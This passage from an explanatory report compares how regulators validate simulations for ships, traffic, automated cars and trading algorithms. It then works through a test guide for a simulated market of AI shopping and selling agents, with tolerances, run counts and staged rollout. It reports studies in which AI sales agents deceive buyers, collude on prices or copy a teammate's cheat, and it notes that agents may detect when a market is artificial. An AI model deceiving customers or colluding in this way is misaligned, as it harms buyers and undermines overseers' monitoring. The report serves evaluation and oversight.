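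The regulation also distinguishes between open-loop tests, in which the surroundings don't respond to what the car does, and closed-loop tests, in which they do. A recorded traffic scene is open-loop, so if the car brakes unexpectedly, the recorded van behind it carries on as before and may drive through it. In a closed-loop test the van brakes too, so its simulated driver has to behave like a real one. OpenAI's replays of recorded conversations are mostly open-loop, since the user never answers the new model's reply. A simulated society has to be closed-loop, which makes it harder to validate.

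The EU has relaxed its limits on the number of automated cars first for the simplest task, parking. Approvals of fully automated vehicles under the EU's small-series scheme cover at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h, only in parking areas designated for the system. It also adds physical tests, such as placing the smallest person the system should detect, or a stand-in, behind a bend on a ramp.

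A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require simulations to meet strict credibility criteria. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) combines virtual, track and real-world tests with monitoring after the cars are in use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft also required evidence that the track and road tests were credible. This is sensible because a track is artificial too, and a car's sensors may register a foam pedestrian differently from a person in a wet coat.

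### Trading algorithms

Of the four cases, financial markets most resemble a society of AI agents. Thousands of programs owned by rival firms trade with one another, and the firms change them often. The EU's main rules for these programs took effect in January 2018. As adopted, they require a firm to test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from the live market before using it. The firm must check that the algorithm does nothing unintended, keeps working in stressed markets and does not contribute to disorderly trading.

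Exchanges have to give firms somewhere to test their algorithms. This can be a simulated market that reproduces the real one "as realistically as possible", including disorderly conditions, or a set of dummy securities on the exchange's own systems. Firms must certify that they have done the testing and explain how. The rules set no tolerance for how closely the simulated market must match the real one. A firm can't include its rivals' algorithms in the test, because they are secret.

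The most famous failure took place in the United States in May 2010, before these rules existed. Share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. US regulators traced much of the fall to one investor's algorithm, which was selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their overall holdings. These trades raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

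Researchers still disagree about how much this algorithm mattered, but the case shows what an open-loop test can miss. In a test on recorded prices and volumes from an ordinary day, the algorithm would have sold its contracts steadily and caused no trouble, because recorded volume doesn't rise in response to a sale. A tester could have found the problem only with simulated high-speed traders that reacted as the real ones did.

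Testing can also miss faults in how a firm installs its software, however well it tests the code itself. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital put new trading code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had an old, unused function, which the new system accidentally activated, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell gradually over the day. It sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. The algorithm worked more or less as designed, and British regulators fined the bank for weaknesses in the controls around it.

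The European rules require safeguards during live trading as well as testing beforehand. A firm must introduce a new algorithm with limits on things like the number and value of its orders. It must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move too far too fast. These measures can limit the damage even if nobody foresaw the cause, but they can also fail. In the Citigroup case, some controls stopped more than half of the mistaken order, but others failed to stop the rest.

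### More evidence for more serious decisions

Two general standards address how much evidence a simulation needs. NASA wrote one of them, NASA-STD-7009, for models and simulations after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam had hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage. The accident investigators found that the foam was up to 640 times larger in volume than the debris used to calibrate Crater. The program predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted the result because Crater usually overestimated. They had no data showing that it also overestimated damage from pieces that large.

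The first edition of the standard, from 2008, rates a simulation's credibility from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including the quality of the input data, the uncertainty of the results and the qualifications of the people involved. For validation, a simulation scores 1 if it agrees with simple reference cases, 2 if it agrees with experiments on small parts of the problem, 3 if it agrees with experiments on the problem of interest, and 4 if it agrees with data from the real system in use. IMO's software tests alone would probably score 1. NASA also requires engineers to warn the decision-maker explicitly when they have used a simulation outside its limits.

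ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, published a similar standard for medical devices, V&V 40, in 2018. The developer first states the question and specifies how the simulation will help answer it. The risk of relying on the simulation depends on how much it influences the decision compared with other evidence, and on how serious the consequences would be if the decision were wrong. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence for the simulation has to be. A developer might compare the simulation with one device under one condition, or with many devices across their whole working range.

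A standard example is a blood pump that may damage red blood cells. Engineers can simulate how much damage it does. A moderate amount of evidence for the simulation may be enough if surgeons will use the pump for a few hours during an operation, but the simulation needs stronger evidence if the pump will support a patient's failing heart for much longer, because an error could do more harm.

NASA and the EU regulation on automated cars use the same two criteria, influence and consequence, to decide how critical a simulation is. Neither general standard supplies numerical tolerances. They give developers a way to decide what is enough and instruct them to record their reasons, so that others can object.

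Under this approach, a company that uses a simulated market of AI agents only to choose which agent to try with 50 customers needs fairly little evidence, because the trial will provide more. A regulator who wants to know whether a million agents will fix prices may have no evidence except the simulation, and the consequences could be serious. Both criteria then call for the strongest validation, even though reference data are scarcest in this case.

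### The four cases compared

The table compares the cases on four points that help to explain why regulators accept each simulation.

| Case | Narrow purpose | Observable reference data | Stable behaviour | Checks after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship evacuation | Yes: four fixed scenarios and a time limit | Good for walking and doors, poor for whole ships | Good, because the scenarios leave out fear and smoke | Safety drills |
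| Road traffic | Yes: the effects of a particular project | Very good: counts and journey times | Good on existing roads, weaker once a new one opens | Counts after opening |
| Automated cars | Yes: one system in stated conditions | Good: track and road tests of the same car | Good for the car's physics, weaker for software and other road users | Incident reports from the manufacturer |
| Trading algorithms | Yes for one algorithm, no for the whole market | Excellent: records of every order | Poor: rivals adapt all the time | Constant monitoring, limits and trading halts |

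Regulators sometimes rely more on simulation where the reference data are worse. Markets have the best records of the four, yet regulators rely least on simulation there. Evacuation has the worst data on the group as a whole, but a simulation can still decide whether a design passes. The IMO can accept this because it asks a narrow question and adds a safety margin. It also leaves out most of the behaviour that is hard to predict, which makes the result less useful as a forecast.

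Stable behaviour matters most. A count of last year's traffic is a good guide to next year's because most people drive to the same jobs, but last year's trading records describe algorithms that their owners may have replaced. Checks after approval are therefore slowest for roads, where an evaluation may come five years later, and fastest for trading, where firms have seconds to carry them out.

A regulator's acceptance also doesn't prove that a simulation is accurate. Regulators must decide on ships and roads before anyone builds them, and a simulation with known faults may still be better than an engineer's guess. IMO acknowledges in its guidelines that the data are lacking, and the British guidance warns against relying too heavily on the limits it sets.

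A market of AI agents would be very well recorded but unstable, so the trading rules are the closest precedent. A regulator that followed them would require each company to test its own agents, and would not accept a simulated market as proof that the real one will stay orderly. It would also want spending limits, a way to stop every agent at once, and someone monitoring the agents while they trade.

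## A qualification test for a simulated society, worked through

Suppose a company runs an online market for household goods and wants to let AI agents do the trading. A customer's agent would look for a kettle, and the sellers' agents would answer its questions, set prices and take the payment. The company simulates the market first, hoping to use the results as evidence that the agents will rarely collude or commit fraud. The test guide below illustrates what a regulator could ask for. It is not an existing standard, and every figure without a named source is invented.

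### The permitted use

The guide's first entry states the only claim that the simulation may be used to support, which is that fewer than 1 market-week in 10,000 contains a serious incident. The claim covers markets with ten sales agents and up to 100 shopping agents, all running on listed models. A market-week is one week of trading in one market. A serious incident is one in which sales agents collude on prices or one owner's agents defraud at least ten customers.

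The entry counts owners because one agent can run many seller accounts. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies agents that do this to sell fraudulent goods under differently worded listings. If the guide counted accounts, an agent that cheated nine customers from each of five accounts would not be recorded as causing a serious incident.

The unit of a fraud limit matters as much as the number. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), about 1.5 in every 10,000 card payments were fraudulent between 2022 and 2024. Most of these were made by criminals using stolen details, so the figure is useful only for scale. A limit of 1 fraud in 10,000 purchases would be slightly stricter than the card rate. But at the card rate, a market with 500 purchases a week would have at least one fraud in about 7% of weeks, so a limit of 1 market-week with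 fraud in 10,000 would be far stricter if it covered every small fraud.

### Reference data

The reference data come from a pilot in which agents running on the same models trade real goods in small, separate markets with low spending limits. The company may adjust its simulation to fit the data from half of these markets, and the evaluator tests it against the other half.

Little such data exists today. In the closest example, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded for the same 69 people in four copies of a market at once, but people exchanged goods based on only one of them. That one real market had about $4,000 of sales. The participants were colleagues with $100 each, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive, so the project is a poor source of data on fraud.

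Fraud is also easier to count in a simulation. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), each sales agent privately chose an item's true quality and the quality it advertised, so the software could identify every lie. In a real market, fraud can be counted only through complaints and test purchases. The guide therefore compares simulated complaints with real ones, and uses the complete count only for the simulated incident rate.

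Lei and colleagues found that sales agents deceived buyers when ratings were the only check on them, but deceived them less when buyers could claim a deposit from a seller who had lied. An earlier experiment had found the same, and the researchers treat this agreement as validation. The agreement is weaker evidence than a numerical match because it concerns only the direction of two effects. The earlier experiment also used human buyers rather than agents.

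### A grade for each feature

The guide grades each feature of the simulated world separately, as Europe's capability signatures do for flight simulators. "Specific" means copied from this market, "representative" means matched to data from this market or a similar one, and "generic" means plausible but not matched to data.

| Feature | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Models that run the agents | Specific | Same versions as in the real market |
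| Search, messages, offers and payments | Specific | Copy of the live software |
| Sellers' instructions to their agents | Representative | Instructions used in the pilot |
| Customers' requests | Representative | Sample from the pilot |
| Goods, costs and stock | Representative | Wholesale price lists |
| Complaints and refunds | Generic | Fixed rules instead of staff |
| Dishonest human owners | Generic | Scripts based on known frauds |
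| Contact between sellers outside the market | None | Not simulated |

The software can earn the top grade with fairly little work. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, agents needed only five kinds of action. The people around the agents are much harder to copy. Because the simulated people get low grades, the simulation can support a claim about fraud that agents begin themselves, but not one about owners who tell their agents to cheat.

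### Measures and tolerances

The next entry lists what the evaluator compares. As in pattern-oriented modelling, some measures describe individual agents and others the whole market.

| Measure | Pilot markets | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases in which the shopping agent turns down the first offer | 20% | 5 points |
| Sales agents that match a rival's price cut within a day | 45% | 5 points |
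| Median price of a standard kettle | £24 | £1 |
| Gap between the dearest and cheapest seller of that kettle | £6 | £1.50 |
| Time for prices to follow a rise in wholesale costs | 3 days | 1 day |
| Purchases with a justified complaint about a false description | 2% | 0.5 points |

A tolerance should depend on how much an error would change the answer. To test a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the evaluator can raise or lower the share of first offers that the simulated shopping agents turn down by that amount. Serious incidents are too rare for this check, so the evaluator counts near misses, such as two days of unusually high prices. If near misses double, the tolerance is too wide.

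Collusion needs a definition that software can apply. The guide defines it as prices staying at least 10% above the control level for five days without a rise in costs. The control level comes from runs in which sales agents cannot see one another's prices or messages. The evaluator also has to vary the conditions that might encourage collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) examines three: whether sellers can talk to each other, which model they run on, and whether someone in authority pressures them.

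The guide also records prices below cost. The agents in *Agent Bazaar* undercut one another until they sold at a loss. A market like that would pass a test for collusion even as its sellers went bankrupt.

### Expert review

Simulated markets have no test pilots, so fraud investigators and competition economists who have handled real cases fill that role. Under the guide, they read real and simulated transcripts with the labels removed and explain any differences they notice. They may also change the market freely between the listed test conditions, for example by making the largest seller run out of stock. Someone else checks how often the agents suspect the market is artificial.

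The reviewers' most important job is to find out how many incidents the software misses. They hide 100 known cases of collusion and fraud among ordinary runs and count how many the software detects. If it detects only half, the upper limit on the true incident rate for a set of runs with no recorded incidents is twice what it would be with perfect detection. Planted cases may be easier to detect than schemes that agents invent, so the reviewers also read a random sample of the runs in which the software flagged no incidents.

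### Exclusions and retests

The guide excludes markets with more than ten sales agents, models not on the list, other kinds of goods, agreements made outside the market, and collusion that takes longer than a week to develop. It also excludes sellers who are about to leave. Lei and colleagues cite a finding that negative feedback for eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left, presumably because they no longer needed a good reputation. For the same reason, the simulated agents must not know when a run will end.

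Changes to the market's rules require a full retest. In Lei and colleagues' market, a seller's profit on an item is

profit = price − cost of the item − deposit, if a buyer proves a lie.

Suppose a good kettle costs the seller £12, a bad one costs £6, and any kettle described as good sells for £24. An honest seller makes £12 and a liar makes £18. With a £20 deposit, a liar whom a buyer challenges forfeits the deposit and loses £2 overall. If the company later cuts the deposit to £5, the liar makes £13 even when caught, which is more than the honest seller makes. Results from the market with the £20 deposit are therefore weak evidence of how sellers would behave with the £5 deposit.

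Seemingly trivial changes can matter as much. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt a published simulation in which 24 agents try to agree on one of two letters. The original asked the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. When the researchers addressed the model as a player instead, the number of runs that settled on the letter the agents individually favoured rose from 7 of 20 to all 20. Five other changes, such as the order in which agents saw their memories, made no detectable difference, though only large effects would be detectable in 20 runs.

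The guide therefore requires a record of the exact model versions, the full instructions, the format of the agents' memories, the order in which they act, and what happens when the software cannot interpret a reply. Most researchers don't publish this much. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 simulations and found none that fully specified its main request to the language model.

The evaluator must repeat all the tests for a new model, market rule or search ranking. For a change in wording or layout, the evaluator first repeats a smaller set, with perhaps 30 runs before the change and 30 after, the number that Ye and colleagues used for each condition. If any measure moves by more than half its tolerance, the evaluator repeats all the tests. Because real markets change over time, the company also repeats the comparison with live data every three months.

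### Why 30,000 runs

An evaluator who sees no incidents in 30,000 simulated market-weeks can say with 95% confidence, by the 3 ÷ n rule, that the simulator's incident rate is below 1 in 10,000 market-weeks. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no incidents in 30,000 independent market-weeks would be 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

A rule that allows no incidents will often fail a good market. A market with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one incident in 30,000 runs. The guide could instead allow up to two incidents in 63,000 runs, which gives the same 95% confidence. The same market would then pass about 97% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the rule before the runs start, or the company could keep adding runs until the result looked acceptable.

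Either test takes a lot of computing, since each run simulates up to 110 agents for a week. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests using smaller models trained to imitate the most advanced ones. But each smaller model would need to be compared with the one it replaces, especially in how often the two cheat.

### Agents that copy one another

The company might try to save money by counting agents instead of markets. With ten sales agents in each market, 3,000 runs would include 30,000 agents. If none of them cheats, the company could claim that fewer than 1 agent in 10,000 does.

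This would be wrong, because agents in the same market influence one another. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of agents by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of agents in each group and ρ measures how alike they are. If ρ is 0, agents in the same market are no more alike than agents in different ones. If it is 1, either all the agents in a market cheat or none do. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 30,000 agents are worth only about 5,500 independent ones. The upper limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,800, and restoring it would take 16,500 markets instead of 3,000.

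Nobody knows ρ in advance for a new market. Vaid's experiments, in which most agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat, suggest that it can be high. The adjustment is also only approximate for rare events. Counting whole markets avoids the problem, so the guide counts market-weeks, each from a fresh run.

Even fresh runs share the simulator's flaws. If the simulated customers are too trusting, they are too trusting in all 30,000 runs. The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to the simulator, and only a comparison with real markets can show whether it holds there too.

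### How much real data the comparison needs

A common mistake is to accept a simulator because its results do not differ significantly from real ones. Suppose shopping agents turned down the first offer in 20% of 50 real purchases and 30% of 50 simulated ones. With so few purchases, a 10-point difference is not statistically significant, so a company could pass this kind of test by collecting very little data.

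An equivalence test instead requires the company to show that the difference is smaller than the tolerance. When both rates are near p, the number of observations needed on each side is about

2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ tolerance².

The first number in brackets gives a simulator that is wrong by the full tolerance at most a 5% chance of passing, and the second gives a perfect simulator an 80% chance. For rates near 20% and a tolerance of 5 points, the test requires about 1,100 real purchases and 1,100 simulated ones. Halving the tolerance would require four times as many.

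Suppose the evaluator collects 1,100 real purchases and 1,100 simulated ones, and finds 20% in the real markets and 23% in the simulated ones. The measured difference is 3 points, but allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 5.9 points. The simulator fails because the evaluator can't rule out an error of more than 5 points. It would pass if 4,400 purchases on each side gave the same percentages.

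These figures assume independent purchases. With ten purchases from each market and ρ = 0.5, the evaluator needs about 6,000 purchases on each side, which means about 600 real markets. That pilot would be very large but not impossible.

The test becomes impossible when the unit is a whole society. The evaluator may want to compare how often one seller ends up with more than half of all sales. If this happens in about 20% of markets, the test needs 1,100 real markets that have run long enough for a winner to emerge, but those markets do not exist.

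### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A method called prediction-powered inference can make better use of a small amount of real data. The tester runs a large number of simulated trials, repeats a random few of them in reality, and calculates

corrected estimate = average of all simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials.

Suppose shopping agents overpay by £3.00 on average in 10,000 simulated tasks. The company repeats 200 of these tasks in its pilot markets, where the agents overpay by £4.10 on average. In the simulated versions of the same 200 tasks, they overpaid by £3.20. Adding the £0.90 difference to the £3.00 average gives a corrected estimate of £3.90. The real trials alone would have given £4.10, but those 200 tasks were slightly harder than usual in simulation.

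How far the simulation reduces the number of real trials needed depends on how well it predicts individual results. If real and simulated results have the same variance σ², and the two results in each pair have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2 × (1 − ρ) × σ². With enough simulated trials, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from this difference. At a correlation of 0.9 its variance is 0.2σ², so 40 paired trials give as precise an estimate as 200 real trials alone. At 0.5 its variance is σ², so just as many real trials are needed as without the simulation, and at lower correlations the correction makes the estimate less precise.

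*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by giving the simulated results less weight when they predict poorly. With the best weight and a very large number of simulated trials, the variance falls to (1 − ρ²) × σ², so a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 reduces the number of real trials needed by a quarter. But the tester has to estimate that weight, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that with few real trials, the error in that estimate can remove more precision than the simulation adds.

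Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a robot arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They had trained the arm only to put a tomato on a plate and wanted to know how it would handle about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They built a simulated copy of each object from a photograph, then combined 60 paired trials with up to 700 more simulated ones. The correlation was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%.

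They also tested a general-purpose robot model from four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59, and the saving was more than 20%. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The robot and the simulator were the same, so the simulator had apparently done little more than distinguish the hardest position from the others. A simulated market could have the same fault. It might correctly predict that agents overpay more for furniture than for kettles but fail to predict which kettle buyers overpay.

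Prediction-powered inference can't support the claim about serious incidents. If the company pairs 200 real market-weeks with simulated ones and none contains an incident, the average difference is zero and the correction changes nothing. The real data alone would still be consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%. The method is useful for the common measures in the guide, such as prices and rejected offers.

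### Who would do the checking

An evaluator of this market would need the company's trading records, the sellers' private instructions and details of the models, which belong to different firms. No outsider currently has all three, but AI developers have begun to give evaluators internal access.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. This arrangement is a clear improvement on the terms under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

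Giving one evaluator access does not guarantee that anyone else can check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state that they depended on redacted evidence. A test guide is meant to let a second evaluator repeat an entry, so it would lose much of its value if it were redacted to that extent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said repeatable tests matter alongside access. The market's owner could publish the measures, tolerances and results, and let a second evaluator see the trading records in confidence.

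Other evaluators want similar access. Apollo Research reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that it has taken steps towards working inside AI companies. It argues that testing only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier or depend on a company's procedures. Apollo benefits from this conclusion, but the argument also holds for a market, where much depends on how quickly staff investigate complaints.

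The US government is also encouraging outside checks. Anthropic says it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge does not by itself require anyone to compare a simulated market with a real one.

These auditors are also partners of the companies they check, whereas the FAA sends its own team to test a simulator. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them, and that evaluators have proposed minimum conditions covering access, payment that depends on the outcome, and when to withdraw from a case. For the market, a regulator could choose the evaluator and bill the company.

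### Opening the market in stages

After passing in the simulator, a new airline pilot first flies passengers under supervision. The company can open its market in a similar way, allowing only small purchases at first and relaxing the limits as evidence accumulates.

| Stage | Markets and time | Limits | Upper limit on incident rate if none occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 markets, 4 weeks | £20 a purchase, staff approve each one | 7.5% |
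| 2 | 100 markets, 10 weeks | £100 a purchase, payments held for a day | 0.3% |
| 3 | 300 markets, 50 weeks | £500 a purchase, staff review a sample | 0.02% |

The last column is calculated as if every market-week were independent, which is too generous because a market's sellers stay much the same from week to week. If ρ is 0.1 for the 50 weeks in each market, the third stage's 15,000 market-weeks are equivalent to about 2,500 independent ones. The upper limit is then roughly 1 in 850, still far above 1 in 10,000 after more than a year of trading.

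Supervision also works differently, because a captain in the next seat can take the controls within a second or two, while no employee can follow hundreds of agents that close deals in seconds. Holding payments for a day gives staff time to cancel a fraudulent sale, and spending limits cap the loss if they miss it. Unlike an airline, the company can safely stage some emergencies with real customers, for instance by having staff open a dishonest shop and refund anyone whose agent buys from it.

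Before each stage, the company records what the simulation predicts for every measure in the guide, and the evaluator compares the predictions with what happens. If the simulation predicted that agents would turn down 22% of first offers but they turn down 31%, the market goes back to the previous stage's limits while the company finds out why.
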